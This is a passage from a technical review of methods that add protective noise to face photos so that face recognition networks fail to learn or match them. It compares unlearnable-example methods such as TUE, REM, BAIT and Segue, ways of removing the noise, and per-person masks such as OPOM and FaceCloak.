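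*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) also supports the linear separability explanation, since it computes effective noise using only linear classifiers. But linear separability is not the whole explanation, because *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) constructed unlearnable datasets whose noise is not linearly separable. The 2023 paper also found that networks often learn features from unlearnable data that are useful on clean images, so low test accuracy does not prove that a network learned nothing from the photos.

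### One pattern per photo or per person

Huang and colleagues compute two forms of noise. Sample-wise noise differs for each image. Class-wise noise is one pattern shared by all images of a class, which in face data means all photos of one person.

Class-wise noise usually lowers accuracy more than sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard network, ResNet-18, reached 16.42% accuracy on clean test images after training on data with class-wise noise, against 19.93% with sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 3.95% and 14.81%. Computing class-wise noise takes about 10% of the time needed to train a network on the data, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise also holds up better against data augmentation, the random changes that trainers make to images during training. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to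 58.51% with sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% with class-wise noise.

Even random class-wise noise works, because the name and the pattern always occur together. The trainer can get around it by stopping early, at about the 15th pass through the data, when the network has learned from the images but does not yet depend on the noise. Huang and colleagues report that their computed noise stays effective throughout training.

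If Ruth adds the same pattern to all her photos, a trainer who finds one of them in both its original and its altered form can subtract one from the other and remove the pattern from the rest. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer different noise for each image, and their synthetic noise varies within a class. Ruth could change her pattern from time to time, but this would weaken the protection somewhat. When Huang and colleagues gave each image one of two class-wise patterns at random, the trained model's accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%.

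### Noise for other datasets and other kinds of training

Ruth keeps taking new photos, so it would help if noise computed once worked on all of them. Ren, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) by swapping the noise between images of the same class. Swapping error-minimising noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.88% to 30.74%, so part of the noise's effect had depended on the particular image. Swapping synthetic noise made almost no difference.

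Their own method, TUE, adds a term to the objective that rewards linear separability. Let σₐ be the average distance of the noise patterns of class a from their mean, and let d be the distance between the means of classes a and b. The term is the average of

(σₐ + σ_b) / d

over all pairs of classes. It falls when the patterns within a class become more alike or when the classes move apart. TUE noise computed on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles reduced accuracy on photos of house numbers to about 10%, the level of guessing. Error-minimising noise from CIFAR-10 left it at 27.59%.

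Noise does carry over from one face to another, but that alone is weak evidence that the shared layout of aligned faces helps this kind of noise. Noise also carries over from frogs to house numbers, which share no layout.

TUE also aims to protect photos from contrastive learning, a form of training without labels. The trainer makes two altered copies of each photo, and the network learns to give both copies similar embeddings. Error-minimising noise works through its link to the labels, so it is almost useless here. A network trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, reached 89.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the noisy images and 90.04% with clean ones. TUE also computes its noise to make the contrastive task easy, which lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 52.38%, while accuracy in ordinary training stayed at 10.67%. It was less effective against MoCo, another contrastive method, which reached 63.38%.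 In each case Ren and colleagues computed the noise with the same contrastive method they tested it on, but someone protecting their photos could not be sure which method a trainer would use.

### The face experiments

Huang and colleagues tested their noise on CASIA-WebFace, which has photos of 10,575 people. They trained on 80% of each person's photos and tested on the rest. In the partial setting, they protected all training photos of 50 randomly chosen people and left everyone else's clean. They computed the noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate and photos of 100 people from CelebA, because a real protector would not have the trainer's dataset. They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a different type of network, on the mix of protected and clean photos.

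The first test was closed-set recognition on the clean test photos. The network correctly identified 16% of the photos of protected people and 86% of the others. This protection is strong but far from complete, since random guessing among 10,575 names would be right less than 0.01% of the time. The trainer would hardly notice the damage, because 50 protected people lower overall accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

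Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with synthetic noise and measured an accuracy of 13.6% for the 50 protected people and more than 80% for the rest. Their noise contains no information about faces, so the effect does not depend on disturbing the features a network computes around the eyes or mouth.

The second test, verification, is closer to what deployed systems do. The system compares the embeddings of two photos to determine whether they show the same person. Huang and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of photos of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of photos of different people. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

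| Setting | People protected | Test | Protected | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 50 of 10,575 | naming clean WebFace photos | 16% correct | 86% correct |
| Partial | 50 of 10,575 | 6,000 clean WebFace pairs | AUC still good, but lower | higher AUC |
| Full | all 10,575 | 6,000 LFW pairs | AUC 0.5321 | AUC 0.9975 |

The clean comparison is the other people in the same training set in the partial setting, and a second network trained on clean photos in the full setting.

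The network was almost useless when everyone was protected, but when only 50 people were, it still verified them well, although it could rarely name them. It had learned to tell faces apart from the photos of the 10,525 unprotected people, and this ability carried over to the protected people as it would to anyone outside the training data. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good face network.

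The noise had therefore mostly spoiled the link between a face and a name in the network's final layer, which face recognition systems normally discard. A trainer with one clean photo of a protected person could still match new photos against it. The verification result is the relevant one for most deployed systems, and in the partial setting it favours the trainer.

### Why most protection will be partial

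Protecting a whole dataset requires everyone in it, or the website that hosts it, to take part. The 50 people in the experiment made up about 0.5% of the dataset. They would make up about 0.002% of WebFace42M, which has two million people.

Huang and colleagues also varied the protected share of CIFAR-10. When they added sample-wise noise to a random 80% of the images, ResNet-18 reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone and 94.95% when trained on an entirely clean dataset. The protected images added little, but the clean 20% was enough to train a fairly accurate network.

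Random protection of this kind differs from one person protecting every photo of themselves. Yu and colleagues applied synthetic noise to all training images of one CIFAR-10 class and left the others clean. Accuracy was 2.7% on that class and 94.7% on the other nine. Ruth would benefit in this way only if all her photos in the training set carried the noise, including old ones and any that friends posted with her name. If some are clean, the network can learn her face from those. It is hard to infer from CIFAR-10 how many clean photos the network would need, because 20% of a class there is 1,000 images, while 20% of an average person's photos in MS1MV2 is about 14.

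### Removing the noise

A trainer who suspects that some photos carry noise can try to remove it before or during training. The simplest method is to convert the photos to greyscale, which keeps a weighted sum of red, green and blue at each pixel and discards the colour. The effect depends on how much of the noise is colour. If a pattern raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4, the usual weights of 0.299 and 0.587 make the two changes cancel almost exactly. With the random signs of the worked example, only part of the noise cancels. The length of the pattern falls from 6.1 to about 2.3, which is still more than nine times the interference from the face, so the noise may remain readable.

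JPEG compression removes fine detail. As *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes, JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, and divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a constant, and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the constant for a fine pattern is 40. Noise that changes single pixels by 6 levels at random typically changes the strength of each pattern by about 6, which rounds to zero where the photo has little detail. Noise that raises the whole block by 6 levels, as a square of synthetic noise can, changes only the coarsest pattern, by 48, which is usually enough to remain after rounding.

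*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) directly measured how compression weakens the noise in images altered to disrupt image generators. Before compression, most pixel changes were close to the largest increase or decrease allowed. Afterwards, they formed a bell curve around zero. Zhang and colleagues list compression among the routine operations that online services perform without knowing an image is protected, so a service could weaken Ruth's noise before a trainer sees her photo.

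If noise is linearly separable, a trainer can estimate its patterns and remove them from every image. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* does this with Orthogonal Projection, which makes data with class-wise, linearly separable noise learnable again. In the worked example, removing one person's pattern removes one of the 37,632 directions in which crops can vary. Removing a pattern for each of 10,575 people would remove more than a quarter of those directions, so the method might damage face data more than it would damage a dataset with ten classes.

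### Adversarial training and robust noise

In adversarial training, the trainer adds noise too. Before each training step, the trainer finds the change of up to ρₐ per pixel that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered photo. If ρₐ is at least as large as the protector's per-pixel limit, this change can cancel the protector's pattern completely, so the network cannot rely on it.

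Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 images to 85%. When they raised the limit on their protective noise to 24/255, against a trainer's limit of 8/255, accuracy fell only to 79% and the noise became much easier to see. They point out that 85% is still about ten points below normal training on clean data. Adversarial training itself probably causes most of that gap. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training can give the same accuracy on protected images as on clean ones.

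Fu and colleagues proposed robust error-minimising noise, abbreviated REM (or RUE, after the title of the paper). It adds the trainer's move to the objective:

min_θ Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ρᵤ} max_{‖aᵢ‖ ≤ ρₐ} L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ), yᵢ )

Here ρᵤ is the protector's budget, ρₐ is the trainer's budget, and aᵢ is the trainer's change. The software looks for noise δᵢ that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's worst change. This is possible only if ρᵤ is larger than ρₐ. Otherwise the trainer can choose aᵢ = −δᵢ and get the clean photo back, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the clean photo. In the worked example, a trainer limited to 4/255 can cancel half of an 8/255 pattern, which leaves a length of about 3, still easy to read. The first version of this noise stopped working under ordinary random crops and flips, so Fu and colleagues averaged the objective over random transformations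 of the photo. In their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, the resulting noise still protected the data at trainer limits where earlier methods had failed.

The requirement that ρᵤ be larger than ρₐ puts the protector at a disadvantage. Ruth has to keep ρᵤ small enough for the photo to look normal, and the trainer chooses ρₐ after she uploads it. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), a later robust method, also assumes that the protector's budget is larger. In practice, a trainer with thousands of clean identities has little reason to use adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, because the embedding network will work on Ruth anyway.

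### Starting from a pretrained network

All the results so far concern networks that start from random weights, except where a trainer had clean photos of other people. Operators of face recognition systems often start with an already trained network instead. Li and colleagues tested protective noise in that case by taking networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuning all their layers on protected images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

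The table gives the clean test accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are from Li and colleagues except the 94.95% for clean training from scratch, which is from Huang and colleagues. The last column adds JPEG compression at a medium quality setting of 50. GUE is a method that models the protector and the trainer as players in a game, and BAIT is the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

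| Noise | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.95 | 84.10 | 80.03 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 | 69.91 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 | 63.48 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 | 79.70 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 | 78.34 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 | 68.39 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 17.12 |

TUE was the strongest of the older methods against networks trained from scratch, but it gave almost no protection against a pretrained network. GUE gave more protection against ResNet-18, but the larger ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy. With both pretraining and compression, accuracy for every older method came within 17 percentage points of the accuracy from clean training.

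To check that pretraining was the cause, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on the protected images fell as they replaced more layers. A network with random weights has no useful features, so learning the noise is the quickest way to reduce its loss. A pretrained network can reduce its loss just as quickly by using features it already computes that separate the classes.

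BAIT trains the noise to win this competition. It uses one pattern per class and alternates between two steps on a pretrained surrogate. In the first step the surrogate trains normally, so that a photo of Ruth with Ruth's pattern gets the name Ruth. In the second, the software adds Omar's pattern to Ruth's photo and changes the pattern until the surrogate answers Omar:

min_δ L( f_θ(x_Ruth + δ_Omar), Omar ), where θ minimises L( f_θ(x_Ruth + δ_Ruth), Ruth )

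with both losses averaged over all photos and classes. A pattern that passes this test outweighs the face. The software first uses the wrong class that the surrogate finds most plausible, then random classes, and finally the least plausible one. With only the first stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68%, and with all three it was 14.40%. Giving the older methods a pretrained surrogate was much less effective. Error-minimising noise still left an accuracy of 59.84%, and TUE 82.65%.

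BAIT also has limits. The results in the table come from noise computed and tested on the same pretrained network, although BAIT also worked better than the older methods on other types of network. The strongest JPEG compression tested raised accuracy to 68.08%, but it visibly damages the picture. Protected images also still helped the trainer a little. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 71.88% accuracy when 90% of the images were protected and 10% were clean, compared with 67.57% when it was trained on the clean 10% alone.

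### What pretraining means for faces

Li and colleagues did not test faces, so any conclusion about face recognizers from their work is an inference. Besides the datasets already named, they used flower photos, subsets of ImageNet and an image segmentation dataset. None of their classification tasks had more than 102 classes.

Error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10 gave weaker protection when the network had been pretrained on richer or more closely related images. Accuracy was 28.33% after pretraining on house numbers, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 61.82% after ImageNet. A face network has been pretrained on aligned faces to tell people apart, which is almost exactly what the trainer wants it to do with Ruth's photos. Noise that fails against an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 is therefore likely to fail against a face network too. The closest experiment to this situation used two sets of 100 ImageNet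 classes with no overlap, one for pretraining and the other for fine-tuning. Accuracy was 51.98% with error-minimising noise, 59.44% with LSP and 24.22% with BAIT.

The partial verification result from Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and it concerns faces. A commercial network trained on millions of clean faces would have a larger advantage than theirs, which was trained on clean photos of 10,525 people.

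An operator who only adds Ruth's photo to a gallery does no training, so no network learns the shortcut, and the noise matters only if it happens to change the photo's embedding. BAIT has the same limitation because it also works by influencing how a network trains. Even when a trainer does fine-tune a network, freezing its first layers can reduce the noise's effect. Li and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on several kinds of protected data.

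The low accuracies from training from scratch therefore apply mainly to a trainer who builds a new recognizer from a collection in which nearly every photo is protected. They are little help in predicting whether an operator with a pretrained network will be able to recognise one particular person. BAIT could offer better protection against an operator who fine-tunes, but a useful test would need thousands of identities, a network pretrained on faces, and verification as well as naming.

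## Generators that produce perturbations for many faces

Error-minimising noise and BAIT both require a new optimisation for each collection of photos. To protect a photo added later, the software has to repeat the optimisation or reuse an old pattern. A generator is a network trained once to take an image and output a perturbation in a single pass. After training, protecting another photo takes about as long as classifying it.

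A network can replace the optimisation only if it can learn a rule for producing good noise from an image. There is reason to think such a rule exists. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier can sort optimised noise by class, so the patterns for one class must have something simple in common.

### The autoencoder in Learning to Confuse

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator of this kind two years before Huang and colleagues published the min-min objective. Like an autoencoder, the generator has an encoder that compresses the image into a small summary and a decoder that expands the summary into a noise pattern of the original size. The last layer computes ε·tanh(·), which keeps the noise within the perturbation budget ε because tanh lies between −1 and 1.

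The goal is the direct one that Huang and colleagues later replaced with an easier problem, namely a high loss on clean images. Write g for the generator, ξ for its weights and f for an imaginary victim classifier with weights θ:

max_ξ Σ L( f_θ\*(x), y ), where θ\* = argmin_θ Σ L( f_θ(x + g_ξ(x)), y )

The second part models the trainer, who fits a classifier to the noisy images. The first part rewards the generator when that classifier does badly on clean images. Feng and colleagues approximate the solution.

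1. Train a classifier with random initial weights on the noisy images, and record its weights at every step.
2. Go back through the record. At each step, compute how an update on the noisy images would change the classifier.
3. Measure the changed classifier's loss on clean images, and adjust the generator to raise it.
4. Start again with a new random classifier, 500 times in all.

The researchers keep the record for stability, because neither network converged when they simply updated the two in turn. A version that uses less memory needs no record because it adjusts a copy of the generator while the classifier trains.

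On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 levels out of 255, clean test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but with a budget of about 77 levels. On two ImageNet classes, a songbird and a jellyfish, with a budget of about 26 levels, it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the test set had only 100 images. The noise also spoiled training for other types of network. With a small change to the objective, Feng and colleagues could choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. When they tried to make it read each digit as the next one up, it did so for 79.7% of test images.

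Feng and colleagues also showed that the generator had learned a general rule. They ran it on test images that were not used in its training and gave only the resulting noise to a classifier trained on noisy data. On CIFAR-10, the classifier named the right class 72.98% of the time, far more often than it did for clean images.

This generator receives only the image, so it has to identify the class before it can output that class's pattern. That is feasible with ten kinds of object, but with thousands of people the generator would have to be a good face recognizer itself. If it mistook a photo of Ruth for one of Omar, it would output Omar's pattern. Feng and colleagues did not test faces.

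### How Segue works

*Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by giving the generator a code for the person in the photo. (This is not the Zhang team that surveyed protective perturbations.) The code is a 16-bit binary number, so person 5 gets thirteen zeros followed by 101. The encoder turns the photo into a stack of feature maps, and the software adds the code to the stack as extra channels. A convolution layer then mixes the two and restores the original number of channels, and the decoder turns the result into a perturbation. Sixteen bits can number 65,536 people. MS1MV2 has more, but the code length is adjustable and 17 bits would be enough.

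If the photos have no names, Segue uses pseudo-labels. A network trained on CelebA computes an embedding for each photo, and K-means clustering sorts the embeddings into K groups by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average of its group. The group number then replaces the name. The protector still has to know K, the number of people. Zhang and colleagues say that the noise transfers equally well as long as the clustering is more than 80% accurate, but true labels worked much better than pseudo-labels in their comparison. Without any code, training had difficulty converging.

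Write G(x, c) for the perturbation that the generator outputs for photo x and code c, and CE for cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The surrogate f, a ResNet-18, and the generator have these losses:

L_f = CE( f(x + G(x, c)), y )

L_G = α·CE( f(x + G(x, c)), y ) + β·‖G(x, c)‖₂

Both networks minimize the same classification loss, so this is the min-min objective with a generator in place of separate noise for each photo. Training alternates between one pass through the data for the surrogate, with the generator fixed, and four passes for the generator, with the surrogate fixed. It ends after 20 passes, or earlier if the surrogate's loss on altered photos falls below 0.001.

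The second term of L_G is meant to keep the noise small, but with α = 1 and β = 0.001 it has little effect. A 224×224 colour photo has 150,528 values. Noise that changes each of them by the full 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, which adds 0.012 to the loss. By comparison, a surrogate that guesses at random among ten people has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The penalty therefore matters only once the surrogate identifies the person in almost every photo correctly. Until then, the hard limit of 8/255 restrains the noise.

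A distortion layer between the generator and the surrogate damages the protected photos during training, so that the generator learns noise that survives damage. The layer makes adversarial changes of up to 1/255, flips one photo in ten horizontally and one in ten vertically, sharpens and blurs. The blur probably contributes nothing, because its standard deviation of 0.2 pixels gives a neighbouring pixel about four millionths of the weight of the central one. Zhang and colleagues say the layer also simulates JPEG compression, but they leave it out of their list of settings.

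### Protection, transfer and speed

Zhang and colleagues tested Segue on small collections. WebFace10 contains photos of ten people picked at random from CASIA-WebFace, with 1,300 for training and 200 for testing. A ResNet-18 trained on the clean photos reached 75.0% accuracy, while one trained on photos perturbed by Segue reached 10.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On WebFace50, which has 50 people and 1,300 test photos, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 2.5%, where guessing would give 2%. These are closed-set tests of networks trained from scratch, the setting most favourable to the protector.

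Oh, Park and Lee (2026) independently obtained a similar result in *Unlearnable Faces*. They rebuilt Segue from its description and, using the true labels, measured 3.4% on 50 people from CASIA-WebFace at full resolution, against 70.0% for clean photos. Segue gave almost no protection to people outside the generator's training set when their labels were guessed from the most similar known face and the faces were cropped and resized.

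The trainer's choice of network made little difference. Zhang and colleagues computed the noise with a ResNet-18 and trained five types of network on data containing it, and accuracy stayed between 10.5% and 12.5%. The older methods were much less effective against Inception-V3, which reached between 56% and 77% on data containing their noise.

The next table shows clean test accuracy, in percent, when each method was computed or trained on WebFace10 and its noise was applied to other people's photos. CelebA10 is especially small, with 20 training photos per person and 100 test photos in total.

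| Noise from WebFace10 | Ten new WebFace people | WebFace50 | VGGFace10 | CelebA10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 14.5 | – | 21.5 | 44.0 |
| LSP | 35.0 | 9.3 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
| REM | 26.5 | – | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| TUE | 52.0 | – | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Segue | 11.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Error-minimising noise and TUE have no entry for WebFace50 because they produce a fixed set of patterns, which cannot be extended from ten people to fifty. Segue can handle the larger set, but its 13.5% is well above the 2.5% it achieved when trained on WebFace50 itself. The identity code may be part of the reason. If the ten training people are numbered 0 to 9, only the last four bits of the code change, so the generator is never trained on codes with a 1 in an earlier position. In a set numbered 0 to 49, 34 people have such a code.

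The generator had not trained on the ten new people in the first column, yet it protected their photos almost as well as those of the people it had trained on. Every photo of one person must use the same code, and different people must use different codes, so separate users would have to coordinate. If Ruth and Omar happened to choose the same code, the trainer's network could use the noise only to narrow the answer down to the two of them, and would have to learn their faces to tell them apart.

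Segue also remained effective against adversarial training. Its distortion layer contains a similar step, with a limit that Zhang and colleagues varied from 0 to 4/255. When the trainer's limit was 4/255, accuracy was 35.5% with the layer's default limit of 1/255 and 16.5% with a limit of 4/255. Adversarial training reached 65.5% on clean photos and at least 62% on photos with REM noise, which was designed to resist it. But Zhang and colleagues tested trainer limits only up to half the protector's budget of 8/255, which is too small for the trainer to cancel the noise completely. They also report that the noise stayed effective at every JPEG quality they tried and under a blur much stronger than the one in the distortion layer.

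Speed is the clearest gain. Segue took 2.2 seconds to process all of WebFace10 on one graphics card, or less than 2 milliseconds per photo, compared with about 2,100 seconds for error-minimising noise, 6,700 for REM and 7,400 for TUE. Segue's time excludes training the generator, so the saving depends on how many photos it processes. An hour of training, for example, would add 2.8 seconds per photo for 1,300 photos but only 3.6 milliseconds for a million. LSP is also fast without a generator, taking 4.5 seconds with no training.

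Some of the protection comes with a loss of image quality. Oh and colleagues compared protected and original photos using LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference. Segue scored 0.240 and error-minimising noise 0.104, although both limit perturbations to 8/255.

### Does the shared layout explain Segue's success?

If Segue works because aligned faces vary less than general images, Segue and the older methods should do better on faces than on objects. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison across three ten-class datasets of 224×224-pixel images, one of objects and two of faces.

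| Clean test accuracy (%) | ImageNet10 | WebFace10 | VGGFace10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 71.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Error-minimising | 30.0 | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| LSP | 28.5 | 31.5 | 57.5 |
| REM | 24.5 | 11.5 | 30.0 |
| TUE | 60.5 | 33.5 | 82.0 |
| Segue | 14.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

Segue's noise was slightly more effective on both face sets than on ImageNet10. But if ImageNet10 also has 200 test images, the gap between 14.0% and 10.5% is seven images, or about one standard error, and could easily be due to chance. The older methods show no consistent advantage for faces. Error-minimising noise did better on both face sets, LSP did worse on both, and REM and TUE did better on WebFace10 but worse on VGGFace10.

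Segue also reduced accuracy from 91.67% to 10.12% on CIFAR-10, whose images share no layout, so a generator of this kind doesn't need a regular layout. A regular layout could still help, for instance by reducing the number of training photos or the strength of noise the generator needs. These results aren't enough to tell whether it does, because accuracy was already close to chance on every dataset and could hardly have fallen further on faces.

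The table also mixes the effect of layout with several other things:

- Zhang and colleagues describe resizing the photos but no alignment step. The photos in CASIA-WebFace come aligned, while those in VGGFace2 come as loose crops, so the two face sets may differ in layout themselves.
- Every method was less effective on VGGFace10 than on WebFace10. That fits a benefit from alignment, but Zhang and colleagues put it down to VGGFace10's higher image quality, which makes the faces easier to learn. The clean accuracies of 83% and 75% support them.
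- Ten classes picked at random can be easy or hard to tell apart, whatever they show.
- Segue receives the true label as a code. It could in principle ignore the photo and output one fixed pattern per class, and then the layout would make no difference to it.
- LSP depends heavily on the size of its squares. On ImageNet10, accuracy was 64.0% with squares of 8 pixels and 28.5% with squares of 56.

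Results for the same method also vary widely between experiments. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 11.5%, 17.0% and 19.0% for a ResNet-18 on WebFace10 with REM in different comparisons. On 50 people from CASIA-WebFace, they measured 9.3% for LSP and 11.2% for TUE, but Oh and colleagues measured 68.3% and 69.7% for their own versions. These gaps of nearly 60 points are larger than any difference between faces and objects in the table.

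### An experiment that varies only the layout

None of the papers discussed here varies only the layout of the images. Such an experiment would make two versions of a single collection of face photos. In one, the software aligns every face to the template. In the other, it also shifts, rotates and rescales each face at random. Both versions need the same people, resolution and number of photos. They should also be resampled the same amount, because resampling blurs an image, and a blurred face is harder to learn.

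To test how much a regular layout helps, the random shift has to come before the noise, so that the generator sees irregular faces and its noise reaches the trainer's network unchanged. Shifting the images after adding the noise would instead test whether the noise still works after being moved. One generator would train on the aligned faces and another on the shifted faces. Running both generators on both sets would show whether the one trained on aligned faces depends on alignment.

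Aligned faces also contain the same kinds of features, such as eyes and lips, which could help a generator. A third version could separate this effect from that of the layout by cutting every aligned photo into small squares and rearranging them in the same scrambled order. Each position would still hold the same part of the face in every image, but the pictures would no longer look like faces. If the generator does as well on the scrambled photos as on the aligned ones, regular positions are enough. Doing as well on the randomly shifted faces would show that facial features are enough.

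The tests would have to be larger and harder than Zhang and colleagues'. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 14.0% and 10.5% requires about 1,400 test photos per version, plus repeated training runs. A smaller perturbation budget, perhaps 2/255, would keep accuracy above the level of guessing, where differences disappear. Running the generator without the identity code would also help, because it would then have to use the photo. An easier first step would be to train Segue on ImageNet10 and use it on WebFace10, since Zhang and colleagues only transferred it from faces to other faces.

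### Patches from a generator trained on faces

Evasion attacks at matching time provide some indirect evidence. They can show what kind of pattern disturbs a trained face network, but not what a network would learn from that pattern during training.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents GenAP, a method for designing a printed spectacle frame meant to let the wearer pass as another person. The usual approach optimises the frame's pixels on a surrogate model, and the result often fails on other recognizers. GenAP instead optimises the input of StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images, and cuts the frame out of the generated image. It still runs a new optimisation for each pair of people, so unlike Segue it saves no computation.

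Xiao and colleagues compared a StyleGAN2 trained on faces with one trained on cars and one left with random weights. They computed the patches using ArcFace and tested them on 400 pairs of photos from CelebA-HQ. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each recognizer accepted as the same person.

| Source of the patch | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, random weights | 26.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
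| StyleGAN2 trained on cars | 98.5 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| The target's own eye region, pasted in | 47.3 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| Best direct optimisation of pixels | 100.0 | 49.8 | 34.3 |
| StyleGAN2 trained on faces | 100.0 | 58.3 | 46.3 |

The car version fooled the surrogate almost every time but rarely worked on the other two recognizers. Only the face version beat direct optimisation. Direct optimisation also benefited from facial features, doing better on CosFace when it started from the target's face (49.8%) than from the attacker's (36.8%).

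In all these tests the frame covers the same area of the same faces, so the differences come from what the patch contains, not from the layout of the attacked photos. This favours face-like features as the explanation, but the tests don't fully separate features from layout. The face version was trained on FFHQ, whose portraits are aligned, so it always draws eyes at about the height of a spectacle frame. A StyleGAN2 trained on randomly shifted faces would show whether the eye position matters. Training on faces is not sufficient by itself, since ProGAN, an older face-generating network, did worse than the pasted eye region.

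This does not support Segue, because a patch and noise in training data have different requirements. A patch has to make a trained recognizer identify a face as someone else's, and drawn eyes provide false evidence for that match. Noise in training data only has to be easier to learn than the face. LSP's coloured squares met that requirement on face photos, although they contain no facial features.

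### One mask for all photos of a person

Person-specific masks are a simpler way to avoid repeated optimisation. The software computes a single perturbation from a few photos of a person, who then adds it to every photo they post later. The masks in this section have also been tested only at matching time, when the new photo is masked and the gallery photos are clean.

Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, short for "one person one mask", compute the mask from at most ten photos. Write Xᵢ for the photos, f for the surrogate's embedding and Δ for the mask. The software looks for the Δ within 8/255 that maximises

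Σᵢ min_w ‖ Σⱼ wⱼ·f(Xⱼ) − f(Xᵢ + Δ) ‖, with all wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The weighted averages Σⱼ wⱼ·f(Xⱼ) fill the space between Ruth's known embeddings, and taking the minimum selects the one closest to the masked photo's embedding. The mask therefore has to move the photo's embedding away from that whole region. If it only moved each photo away from its own clean embedding, the photo could end up near another photo of Ruth.

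Zhong and Deng compared this with more general perturbations. FI-UAP uses one mask per person to move each photo away from its own clean embedding, and FI-UAP-all uses a single mask for everybody. GAP trains a generator to turn a fixed random pattern into a universal perturbation, and GD-UAP looks for a pattern that causes excessive activations in every layer of the network. Their two datasets contain 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities, respectively, whose photos are mixed with more than 10,000 others in the gallery. A photo counts as protected if the closest gallery photo shows someone else.

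*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of photos needed to one. Its system, FaceCloak, computes Ruth's embedding and uses Arc2Face, a face-drawing network, to produce eight synthetic photos of her with different poses, expressions and lighting. It optimises the mask on these photos, moving her embedding towards the most distant face in a gallery and away from the most similar one. On recognizers other than the surrogate, masks from eight synthetic photos worked as well as masks from eight real ones.

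The table shows the percentage of photos protected, averaged over six recognizers, by masks computed on an ArcFace surrogate. The results in the first five rows are from Zhong and Deng, and those in the last two are from Yahn and colleagues. AdvCloak first computes masks for single images, then uses a generator to combine them into one per person.

| Mask | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
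| GD-UAP | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| GAP | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| FI-UAP-all, one mask for everybody | 46.0 | 50.4 |
| FI-UAP, one mask per person | 71.1 | 51.3 |
| OPOM | 76.5 | 59.2 |
| AdvCloak, best version | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| FaceCloak | 85.4 | 80.9 |

FaceCloak's lead over OPOM and GAP is less certain than it looks. Yahn and colleagues copied the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, and their ArcFace rows for OPOM and GAP on ordinary people match Zhong and Deng's rows for a different surrogate. With the right rows, FaceCloak's lead shrinks from 60 points to 42 over GAP and from 11 to 9 over OPOM. The two papers' celebrity datasets have the same name but different photos, because Zhong and Deng avoided people from MS-Celeb-1M and Yahn and colleagues chose people from it. FaceCloak is also allowed to change selected pixels by up to 32/255, four times the others' limit. However, its test was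 harder in one respect, because the gallery held all the person's other test photos at once, while Zhong and Deng's held one at a time.

The same team's older system, Chameleon, also makes a mask for each person, but needs several photos. Its masks protected 71.7% of photos in a separate verification test on CelebA-HQ, compared with 82.9% for FaceCloak.

The third and fourth rows are the most useful for the question of layout because the two methods share an objective. A single mask hid about half the new photos of 500 different people. This is what we would expect if each pixel of the mask always fell on the same part of a face. But the mask's training data included other photos of the same 500 people, so the result doesn't show that the mask would work on people outside that data. Universal perturbations also aren't specific to faces. Zhong and Deng trace them to work by Moosavi-Dezfooli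 and colleagues, who found them for classifiers of general images.

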